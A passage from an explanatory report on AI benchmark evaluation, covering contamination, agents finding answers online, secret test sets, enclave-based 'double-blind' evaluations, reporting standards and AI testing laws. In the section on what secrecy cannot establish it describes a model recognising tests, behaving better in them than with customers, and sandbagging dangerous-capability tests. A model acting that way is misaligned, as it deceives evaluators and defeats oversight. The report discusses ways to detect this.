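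The versions that hadn't seen the answer scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Seeing it raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. Unlike in the MATH experiment, the gain remained after rewording, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. It was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh also changed the structure of the database or code.

The two results probably differ because of what the models had to remember. To score on MATH, a model had to reproduce a whole solution, while Singh's models only had to link a task to one of four options, and rewording did not change that link. So rewording an old multiple-choice test may not remove the effect of contamination. The size of Singh's gains won't carry over to ordinary benchmarks, because the models were trained on each fact 64 times and had no other way to work out the answers.

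### Detecting and correcting contamination

Outsiders rarely have a developer's training data, so they usually can't search it for test questions. Even when they can, a search for matching text misses paraphrases and translations. An evaluator can instead examine the model, by asking it to complete a question from the first few words or by checking whether it gives the test's exact wording a suspiciously high probability.

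Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tried the probability methods on an 8-billion-parameter model whose contaminated questions were known. On MMLU, when the model had seen a contaminated question once, the best method gave it a higher suspicion score than a clean question 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 79% with 16 copies and 100% with 64 or more. A clean result is therefore good evidence that the model did not see many copies of a question, but almost no evidence that it did not see one. A few copies may do little harm, as in the MATH experiment, but larger models in that experiment benefited more from the same number of copies.

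Knowing which questions leaked is not enough to correct the score. Suppose Model A had seen 20 of the 198 questions and got all 20 right. Dropping them leaves 150 right out of 178, or 84.3%. But if those 20 were unusually hard and the model would have solved only 10 of them without seeing them beforehand, its uncontaminated score would be 160 out of 198, or 80.8%, level with Model B.

Wei and colleagues deal with this by estimating, for each question, the probability that the model memorized it and the probability that a model that hadn't seen it would have got it right. To calibrate the first estimate, they propose that developers put a few test questions into the training data at known rates. Ten questions were enough for the simple detectors, but the second estimate needs much more data. Only the developer can add questions to the training data.

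### Answers found during the test

Even with clean training data, an agent can find the answers online, as some did on AssistantBench. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested this on six sets of medical and scientific questions. The agent Tongyi Deep Research found pages containing both the question and its answer for about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA and about 3% of those in MedQA, both older medical exams. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited such pages for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, so the risk depends heavily on the agent.

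The paper reports that search inflated scores by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That matches the difference between Tongyi's 24.8% on all 149 and its 20.8% on the 77 for which its searches turned up no suspicious sites. But the researchers detected a leaked answer for only three of the 149, which could add at most two points. The rest of the difference could easily be due to chance or to one group of questions being harder than the other. On MedQA, the agent did worse on the questions where suspicious sites appeared. The evidence that agents find answers is much stronger than the estimate of how much this raises their scores.

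A report should therefore state:

- whether the questions and answers were public, and since when
- the end date of the model's training data, if the developer gives one
- whether the developer had received the questions before, for example in an earlier test
- whether the model could search the web, which sites the evaluator blocked, and whether anyone checked the search logs
- any test for contamination, and how many copies it could have detected

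For Model A, this might read: "The questions and answers have been public since November 2023. Model A's training data runs to January 2026, so it may include them. The model had no web access, and we did not test for contamination."

### Secret questions and closed models

The usual defence is a held-out test set, which the benchmark's owner keeps secret. For each language, MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test. A split like this can also help detect contamination. If the owner divided the prompts at random, a model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it.

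An evaluator can download an open-weight model and run the secret questions on its own computers. To test a closed model, either the evaluator sends the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them, or the developer hands over its valuable weights. Evaluators usually send the questions and rely on a contract or a promise not to keep logs, but these safeguards may not prevent the questions from accidentally leaking into later training.

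### The pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way to avoid this choice in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Its partners were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the Singapore AI Safety Institute, MLCommons, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes the privacy software PySyft. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that AVERI ran unreleased MLCommons prompts and the Singapore institute ran its own prompts. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute had used only public material.

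The tests ran in a secure enclave, a computer whose processors encrypt everything in memory so that the cloud company can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip uses this key to sign a hash, a short code calculated from the software it is running. If anyone changes the software, the hash changes. The signed hash, called an attestation, lets both parties check which software will handle their data before they send it.

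The joint technical report, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), *Double Blind Evals*, sets out seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its prompts and test code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each party asks for the signed hash and checks it.
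4. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model or test, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
5. Each uploads its real material to the enclave.
6. Each reviews the other's code. A party may hide trade secrets in its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, which can't send data out.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever party they agreed on.

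In the pilot, the parties had access to the following:

| Party | What it put in | What it could see | What the enclave hid from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini's weights and code | Its own model and code | The prompts and the model's responses |
| AVERI | AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed | The prompts and responses, which its staff graded | The weights |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context | Its prompts and the responses | The weights |

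The technical report gives no scores for Gemini, so the pilot shows that the procedure can run but adds nothing to what the public knows about the model's safety.

It also describes several ways the pilot fell short of the full design. AVERI knowingly accepted that Google's code included proprietary parts that nobody outside Google could inspect or restrict to approved operations. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source, because the build needs private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

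These gaps matter because an enclave normally protects customers from the cloud company, and here the cloud company also owned the model. Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", a stronger claim than the technical report supports. The evaluators still had to trust Google's hidden code and its attestation service. Even so, the enclave protects the prompts better than a promise not to keep logs, since a forgotten log file could no longer expose them. The signed hash of the software doesn't by itself show that the evaluators tested the same weights Google's customers use.

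Flash-Lite is a small model that ran on a single graphics processor. The largest models would need an encrypted cluster of many machines, which the partners have not yet tried. According to Trask and colleagues, encryption adds less than 5% to the computing, so the main obstacle is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

"Mutual secrecy", a phrase the technical report also uses, describes the pilot better than "double-blind", because the evaluators knew whose model they were testing. In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the researchers who assess them know who received which treatment. AVERI's staff had to judge whether responses were harmful, and knowing that the model was Google's could have influenced their judgment in borderline cases. An evaluator could prevent this by mixing in responses from other models and removing the labels before grading.

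### NIST's tests on blind data

NIST (2026) chose a simpler arrangement for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Data providers give NIST an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers voluntarily give it their models. NIST runs the tests and publishes each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. NIST says in its *FAQs* that it will protect the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

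The programme started in July 2026, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August as the start of testing. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, and in all of them a model must interpret images. One has 641 trials on quantum dots, tiny devices that can hold single electrons. Another has 10,000 on human genetic variants, and the third has 3,000 on recognising public safety events. At launch, the only model listed was an unnamed open-source example from autumn 2025.

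NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. For now, AITE could help a genetics laboratory choose a model for one job, but it can't show which model is best at science. A developer also has to trust NIST with its model, whereas the enclave was meant to make such trust unnecessary.

### What secrecy cannot establish

If the 198 questions given to Model A had been secret, readers could rule out memorized answers as an explanation for its score, but they still wouldn't know whether the questions measure scientific ability. MLCommons warns that a good result on its own benchmark means only that the test found no critical weaknesses, not that the model is safe.

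Secrecy can also make poor elicitation harder to notice. A developer that can't see the questions or responses can't point out that a setting was wrong or that the software cut off the answers. The evaluator can reduce this risk by working out the settings with the developer on public practice questions, then running the secret ones without further changes.

Secrecy also does not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. Experts wrote AILuminate's prompts to be clear-cut and easy to assess, and MLCommons acknowledges that "they are not real prompts". A model that has trained on the public half might recognise the style of the private half without having seen any of it. It could then refuse a harmful request in the test that it would accept from a customer. On a test of dangerous abilities, it could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

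The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025) compares ten methods for detecting sandbagging. An evaluator can also rewrite some prompts to look like ordinary customer requests and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If the model's reasoning is available, it may include a mention of a test, but the lack of a mention proves little. The enclave's attestation covers the software and can't show what the model has inferred about its situation.

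### Mistakes in questions that outsiders cannot see

Public tests have the advantage that outsiders can find their mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues ran the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions through a widely used public harness and found that the solutions scored only about 70%. They could discover this because the solutions and the code were public. They worked with the harness's developers to fix the scoring, and warn that some scores from before August 23, 2025 may be wrong. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research produced a corrected version of SimpleQA, a set of factual questions from OpenAI, after finding wrong answers in its key.

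Only the owner of a secret test and the people it trusts can check it for errors. Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, even though experts had reviewed them. A developer that gets a low score on a secret test can't tell whether its model or the answer key was wrong.

The owner can let independent specialists check a random sample of questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish what they find. If they examine 100 questions and find three with wrong answers, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate is 1.0% to 8.5%. That is too wide to support a claim that one model beats another by two points, but publishing the interval would at least let readers know that. The owner can also publish old questions when it replaces them, so that outsiders can check past scores.

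Secrecy is most worthwhile when memorized answers would be a serious problem and the owner can pay for independent checks. For a small test without such checks, it is often better to publish the questions after the first round and write new ones for the next.

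## Reporting standards, legal duties and how far reports comply

The owner of a secret test can still publish the settings, the number of questions, the uncertainty interval and the date. Since 2025, several groups have set out what else a report should contain. The table below compares six of their documents, all of which are voluntary to follow.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cover tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, as developers describe them in system cards. *Audit Cards* (2025) deals with the circumstances of an outside evaluation. *Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues, is a public website that displays results other people have already published. It stores them in Every Eval Ever, the common file format that Batzner and colleagues designed. NIST wrote its AI 800-2 draft for anyone who runs automated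 benchmarks, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its guidance for outside evaluators. Canada's advice, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is for evaluators of every kind. (ISED is the Canadian government's department for innovation, science and economic development.)

| Document | Protocol | Uncertainty | Date of the run | Who ran the test |
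|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Prompts, tools, scaffold, sampling, limits, safeguards, grading | Interval or standard error, and number of runs | No item | No item, but asks who wrote and graded the questions |
| Audit Cards | Scope, methods, access and resources | Not a main heading | Not a main heading | Identity of the auditor and integrity of the process |
| Evaluation Cards with Every Eval Ever | Temperature and output limit; for agents, also the harness, plan and limits | No check, and score comparisons ignore sampling error | The format can record it | Developer, outsider or both together |
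| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Settings, item-level results and, if possible, transcripts | Interval or standard error | Tracking of results over time | Addressed to developers, buyers and outsiders alike |
| The Network's guidance | All settings, provider, code version, safeguards | Standard error or interval | Timestamps, as an example of metadata | Addressed to outsiders, with no item on their ties |
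| Canada's advice | Metrics, data, model version, settings, prompts | Interval for almost every evaluation | No item, but asks when the dataset was made | Relationship with the developer |

The run date is the item these standards cover least. A developer could meet every STREAM criterion without giving the date of any test, although one criterion covers how long its staff had to consider the results before release. The VERSIO-AI checklist for academic papers does require test dates.

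NIST took comments on its draft until March 31, 2026, and the Network's July guidance still links to the January version. According to Princeton University's comment, NIST advises evaluators in the draft's reporting section to consider publishing item-level results alongside averages, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. NIST also acknowledges in the draft that a statistical interval may leave out the effects of prompt format.

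The Network's guidance is strongest on record-keeping. Evaluators should record each setting they tried, which ones they discarded and why, and label every log as a debugging run, a development run or the final test. These labels let a reader check whether the published score came from the first full run or a later one.

The Network also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published score, because a large gap may mean that the hosting company is serving a faulty version of the model. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators supports a similar check from the developer's side, because a small token budget can hide an ability. But evaluators who look for faults only when their scores are lower than the developer's will gradually move their results toward the developer's, even if the developer was wrong. The report should list every such investigation, and evaluators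 should investigate surprisingly high scores just as thoroughly.

The Network leaves the interpretation of results out of its guidance, but Canada's guidance has a section on it. In ISED's example, one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, and a rival answers 87 correctly. Because the intervals overlap, ISED says, there may be no statistical reason to think the rival is better. That conclusion is correct in this example, because a lead of four answers in 100 can't be significant, but overlapping intervals alone don't establish it.

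### STREAM's 28 criteria

STREAM is the most detailed of the six about what counts as an adequate answer. Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth one point. The 28 criteria fall into six groups, shown here with one example from each:

| Group | Criteria | Minimum | Needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability | The score ranges that would show this, and whether the evaluators set them before the test |
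| Construction and grading | 9 | Number of items the model answered | For a partial test, the size of the whole test and how the evaluators chose the items |
| Elicitation | 3 | Versions tested, whether any was the released one, and which safeguards were on | If they tested only other versions, an estimate of how the released one differs |
| Performance | 3 | An interval or standard error | The number of runs |
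| Baseline | 5 | Number and qualifications of the people who took the same test | How the evaluators recruited them |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion | Whether the evaluators registered this in advance |

Under the uncertainty criterion, Model A's developer would earn half a point for reporting "85.9%, 95% interval 80.3% to 90.0%" and the other half for adding "from one run".

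McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the first group with an invented laboratory test on which science undergraduates average 60%. The test is multiple choice and easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% probably lacks expert skill. A score above 60% shows much less, because a model can pass an easy test and still be unable to help in a laboratory. The developer would then have to test further.

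Readers need to interpret a threshold like this together with the confidence interval. Suppose a model answers 27 of 48 questions correctly, or 56%. The Wilson interval runs from 42% to 69%, so the model's true accuracy could easily be above the threshold. STREAM has separate requirements for reporting the threshold and the interval, but developers should also state whether the whole interval lies below the threshold.

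All of this information has to be in the report itself. A developer's system card that leaves out human expert scores doesn't meet the criterion, even if the benchmark's original paper gives them. This is strict, but readers may well give up if they have to search several papers to interpret one table.

STREAM measures only how well a developer describes its tests. A report on a badly designed test can earn full marks if it describes the design honestly, so a high STREAM score is no evidence that a model is safe.

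### Three system cards from spring 2025

Three of the people who wrote STREAM then applied it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, counted how many of the applicable criteria each test met at least partly:

| Report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
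|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | The best-documented test, a subset of LAB-Bench | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The two best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

(The totals are below 28 because some criteria are alternatives. A developer that gives human scores, for example, doesn't have to explain why they are missing.)

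The developers left out different things, so each could have improved its report by including what another had reported. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one report on at least one test met the minimum, and for eight of those, at least one earned full credit. All three companies used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Only Google's report gave confidence intervals for this test, but it left out human scores, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports included.

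One of the paper's examples shows how a missing detail can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. On the harder version that the test's developers recommend, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The developers published that recommendation only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But OpenAI could have warned readers not to conclude much from the tie by describing the answer format and its likely ceiling.

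The other example is about human baselines. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six tests. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three tests and possibly level on the other three. The comparison with experts makes the results look much more serious than a modest improvement on the previous Gemini would. The paper acknowledges that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did. A fair comparison would probably be less favourable to Gemini on that test.

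All three reports entirely failed the same seven criteria. None printed an example question, and Anthropic's described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons only in general terms. None described elicitation in enough detail or stated what combination of results would have changed the company's conclusion about the risk.

These scores don't show that the companies broke a rule, because STREAM did not exist when they published their reports. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so they are probably better than the 2025 industry average. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately and settled their differences with a third, though only one made the first assessment of Google's tests. They sent their findings to the companies for comment. But all three analysts helped write the standard, and they accept that other people might score some items differently.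 Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was becoming more detailed, so the scores are weak evidence about system cards published in late 2026.

### The record for GPT-5

Reed and colleagues read three documents closely, while Reuel and colleagues used software to collect about 102,000 results. The software combines test results with public catalogues of models and with descriptions of benchmarks that a language model compiled from papers and code repositories.

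Each score has a five-level identifier. For GPT-5's score of 99.4% on "MATH", for example, the identifier consists of the test family (MATH), collection (Artificial Analysis), benchmark (MATH-500), section (advanced mathematics) and measure (accuracy). A reader who finds a different "MATH" score elsewhere can then check whether all five levels match.

On June 4, 2026, the record for GPT-5 held 213 results on 118 benchmarks from 19 organisations. The website runs four checks on a record like this:

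- Reproducibility. Only 11 of the 213 results gave both the temperature and the limit on output length.
- Completeness. For 64 of the benchmarks, the software had found a description, and these had 93% of the expected fields filled in. The others had 11%.
- Provenance. OpenAI had reported 27 of the results and outsiders the other 186.
- Comparability. Three organisations had published MATH-500 scores, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%.

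The 98.9% and the 99.4% in the earlier example both come from Artificial Analysis. Different reasoning settings could easily explain the difference, but the paper doesn't give the setting for either score.

The gap is much larger for another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, where Hugging Face reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. The two organisations may have tested different models, because Meta released several of very different sizes under that name. The website matches names automatically, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that it can make mistakes with ambiguous benchmark names.

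Visitors can choose between a research view, which lists the missing settings, and a summary view for people without technical training. In the summary view, a gap in reproducibility appears as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." This wording is too broad, because the check for an ordinary test covers only the temperature and the output limit. The sentence could apparently appear even for a developer that had published its entire prompt.

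### What the 96.5% measures

Across the whole collection, 48,698 of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure (96.5%) lacked at least one of the basic settings. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Records of agent tests should also contain the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, but none had either.

In 180 cases, the collection had results from both the developer and an outsider for the same model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders' records had 16.6% of the basic fields filled in, and the developers' had 0.0%.

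A field in the database may be empty because the evaluator never published the setting, or published it in a report that nobody copied into the database. Sometimes the setting doesn't exist. For example, OpenAI has not let customers choose the temperature for several of its reasoning models.

Whether the database records a result's settings probably depends a good deal on how the result gets there. Some third-party results come straight from test software, and a converter can copy the settings along with the score. Developers usually publish scores in announcements and system cards, with the settings in a footnote or an appendix. So the 0.0% is good evidence that developers don't publish settings in a form that software can collect, but it doesn't show that they never publish them. Reading the original reports for a random sample of the empty fields could settle this. If 30 of 100 reports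 gave the missing setting, an estimated 22% to 40% of the gaps would be faults in the database.

The same caution applies to the finding that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its descriptive fields filled in (3 of 28). The software had descriptions for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark almost certainly had no description. The figure therefore depends mostly on how many benchmarks the project had covered by June 2026. Every benchmark lacked a link to a preregistered plan and an entry in the optional field for whether it is still in use.

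The check is also narrow, because a record with a temperature and an output limit passes even if it lacks the prompt. A record with the prompt, effort level and tools still fails if it omits the output limit. Gringras and Salahshoor provide better evidence that the problem is real. They searched the papers themselves and found that most gave no test date, though their audit covers academic papers rather than developers' reports.

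### Do checklists help?

People who write checklists worry that others will fill them in without telling readers anything useful. ISED warns that overly rigid rules can encourage gaming. Reuel and colleagues give no grades or pass marks, partly because they expect some developers to present a complete record as proof of a good test.

McCaslin and colleagues made STREAM's questions specific to prevent empty answers. For example, they ask whether anyone independent reviewed the answer key, rather than how the developer made its test. This helps, but the scores still don't measure quality, because a developer that never compared its automated grader with human graders can earn full credit on that criterion by briefly explaining why. A careful reader learns from the explanation that nobody checked the grader, but the full credit misleads anyone who looks only at the total. A published STREAM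 score should therefore always come with the individual answers.

The work of reporting is a more serious problem for small teams. Up to 18 of STREAM's criteria apply to each test and five to the report as a whole, so a report on eight tests could need as many as 149 answers. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a few sentences are enough for many criteria, that one description of the threat or the elicitation can serve several tests, and that they provide a three-page template. They also let developers skip expensive work, such as testing human experts, if they explain why. The Network leaves open which of its recommendations an evaluator with little money should follow first.

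Much of the basic information should take almost no effort to report. A harness already has the model's name, the settings and the time when it sends a question to a model. It could write these into a standard file at the end of the run, and Every Eval Ever has converters for three widely used harnesses. A small team should start with that file, the number of items and a confidence interval, then describe how it checked its grading. Explanations that need expert judgement can wait until somebody intends to rely on the result for an important decision.

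Publishing some details could help an attacker, such as a test question about growing a pathogen or a description of how testers got past a model's safeguards. STREAM allows developers to leave such details out if they give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from it. ISED similarly suggests different versions of a report for the public, trusted bodies and the developer.

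The danger justifies blacking out part of an example question, but not omitting the number of questions, the model version, the date or the interval. It also can't fully explain the gaps in the three system cards. Companies might fear that an example question or a detailed account of elicitation would help attackers or rivals, but stating what results would have changed their conclusions usually carries no such risk. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies leave this out because they weigh many kinds of evidence together and find it hard to fix a rule in advance. They propose that companies publish an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, without promising to follow it mechanically.

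The last objection is that people write new standards faster than they adopt existing ones. Reuel and colleagues list 15 earlier formats and tools, including EvalCards. In August 2026 NIST released another draft, AI 200-2. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests of AI systems. Evaluators have to read both AI 200-2 and AI 800-2 to learn that the two have different purposes.

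Reuel and colleagues agree that "coordination problems are not solved by adding another standard in isolation", and say their format combines existing records instead of asking evaluators to fill in new forms. The format therefore takes little effort to use, but it can display only what someone has already published. McCaslin and colleagues call the reproducibility checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, perhaps the most successful example of a reporting standard. Researchers have a strong reason to fill it in if they want to present a paper there. A company that announces a model on its own website faces no similar requirement unless a customer or a government asks for the information.

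### What the law requires

Laws on AI testing may require a developer either to publish information or to give it only to an authority, which can keep it confidential.

| Law or code | What the developer publishes | What it gives the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data, but no test results | On request, documentation of its testing and the results |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A shortened model report, where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The full model report |
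| California's SB 53 | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outsiders played | Summaries of risks from its own use of its models, and reports of serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Its safety framework | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation of their testing for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and their documentation must cover the criteria, the metrics and how they looked for their tests' limitations.

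Developers can use the code of practice to show that they meet these duties. The Network notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity (a correct result under the test conditions), external validity and reproducibility. The code doesn't prescribe a kind of uncertainty interval or a minimum number of questions, so the AI Office has to judge whether a test is good enough.

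The full model report under the code resembles a STREAM report. It describes how the developer ran and scored each evaluation and elicited the model's capabilities, compares the results with human scores where possible, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The AI Office therefore receives the kind of example that was missing from all three system cards in 2025, but the public may not receive it. The code also requires qualified independent evaluators. The main exceptions are for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed and for a developer that searched early and found nobody suitable.

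Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that hasn't signed the code has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2, 2025.

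California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the public more information. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. When they release a new model of this kind, they must publish the summaries listed in the table. They may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

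A developer's summary can satisfy SB 53 without a confidence interval, a prompt or a run date, because the act lets the developer choose the level of detail. The act requires the developer to state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but not who paid them or whether the developer could veto their report. The AEF-1 standard covers more of these details about outside evaluators, but evaluators follow it voluntarily.

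New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the tests. Before signing the bill that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced much of it with rules closer to California's. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

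The two state laws cover severe harm, so they wouldn't require Model A's developer to publish anything about its 85.9% score on a science test. In Europe, the AI Office could ask for the records behind that score, but a customer could not. A large buyer's contract can require the item-level results, the settings, the model snapshot, the run date and the name of whoever ran the test. A smaller buyer would usually have to rely on what the developer chooses to publish, or run the test itself.
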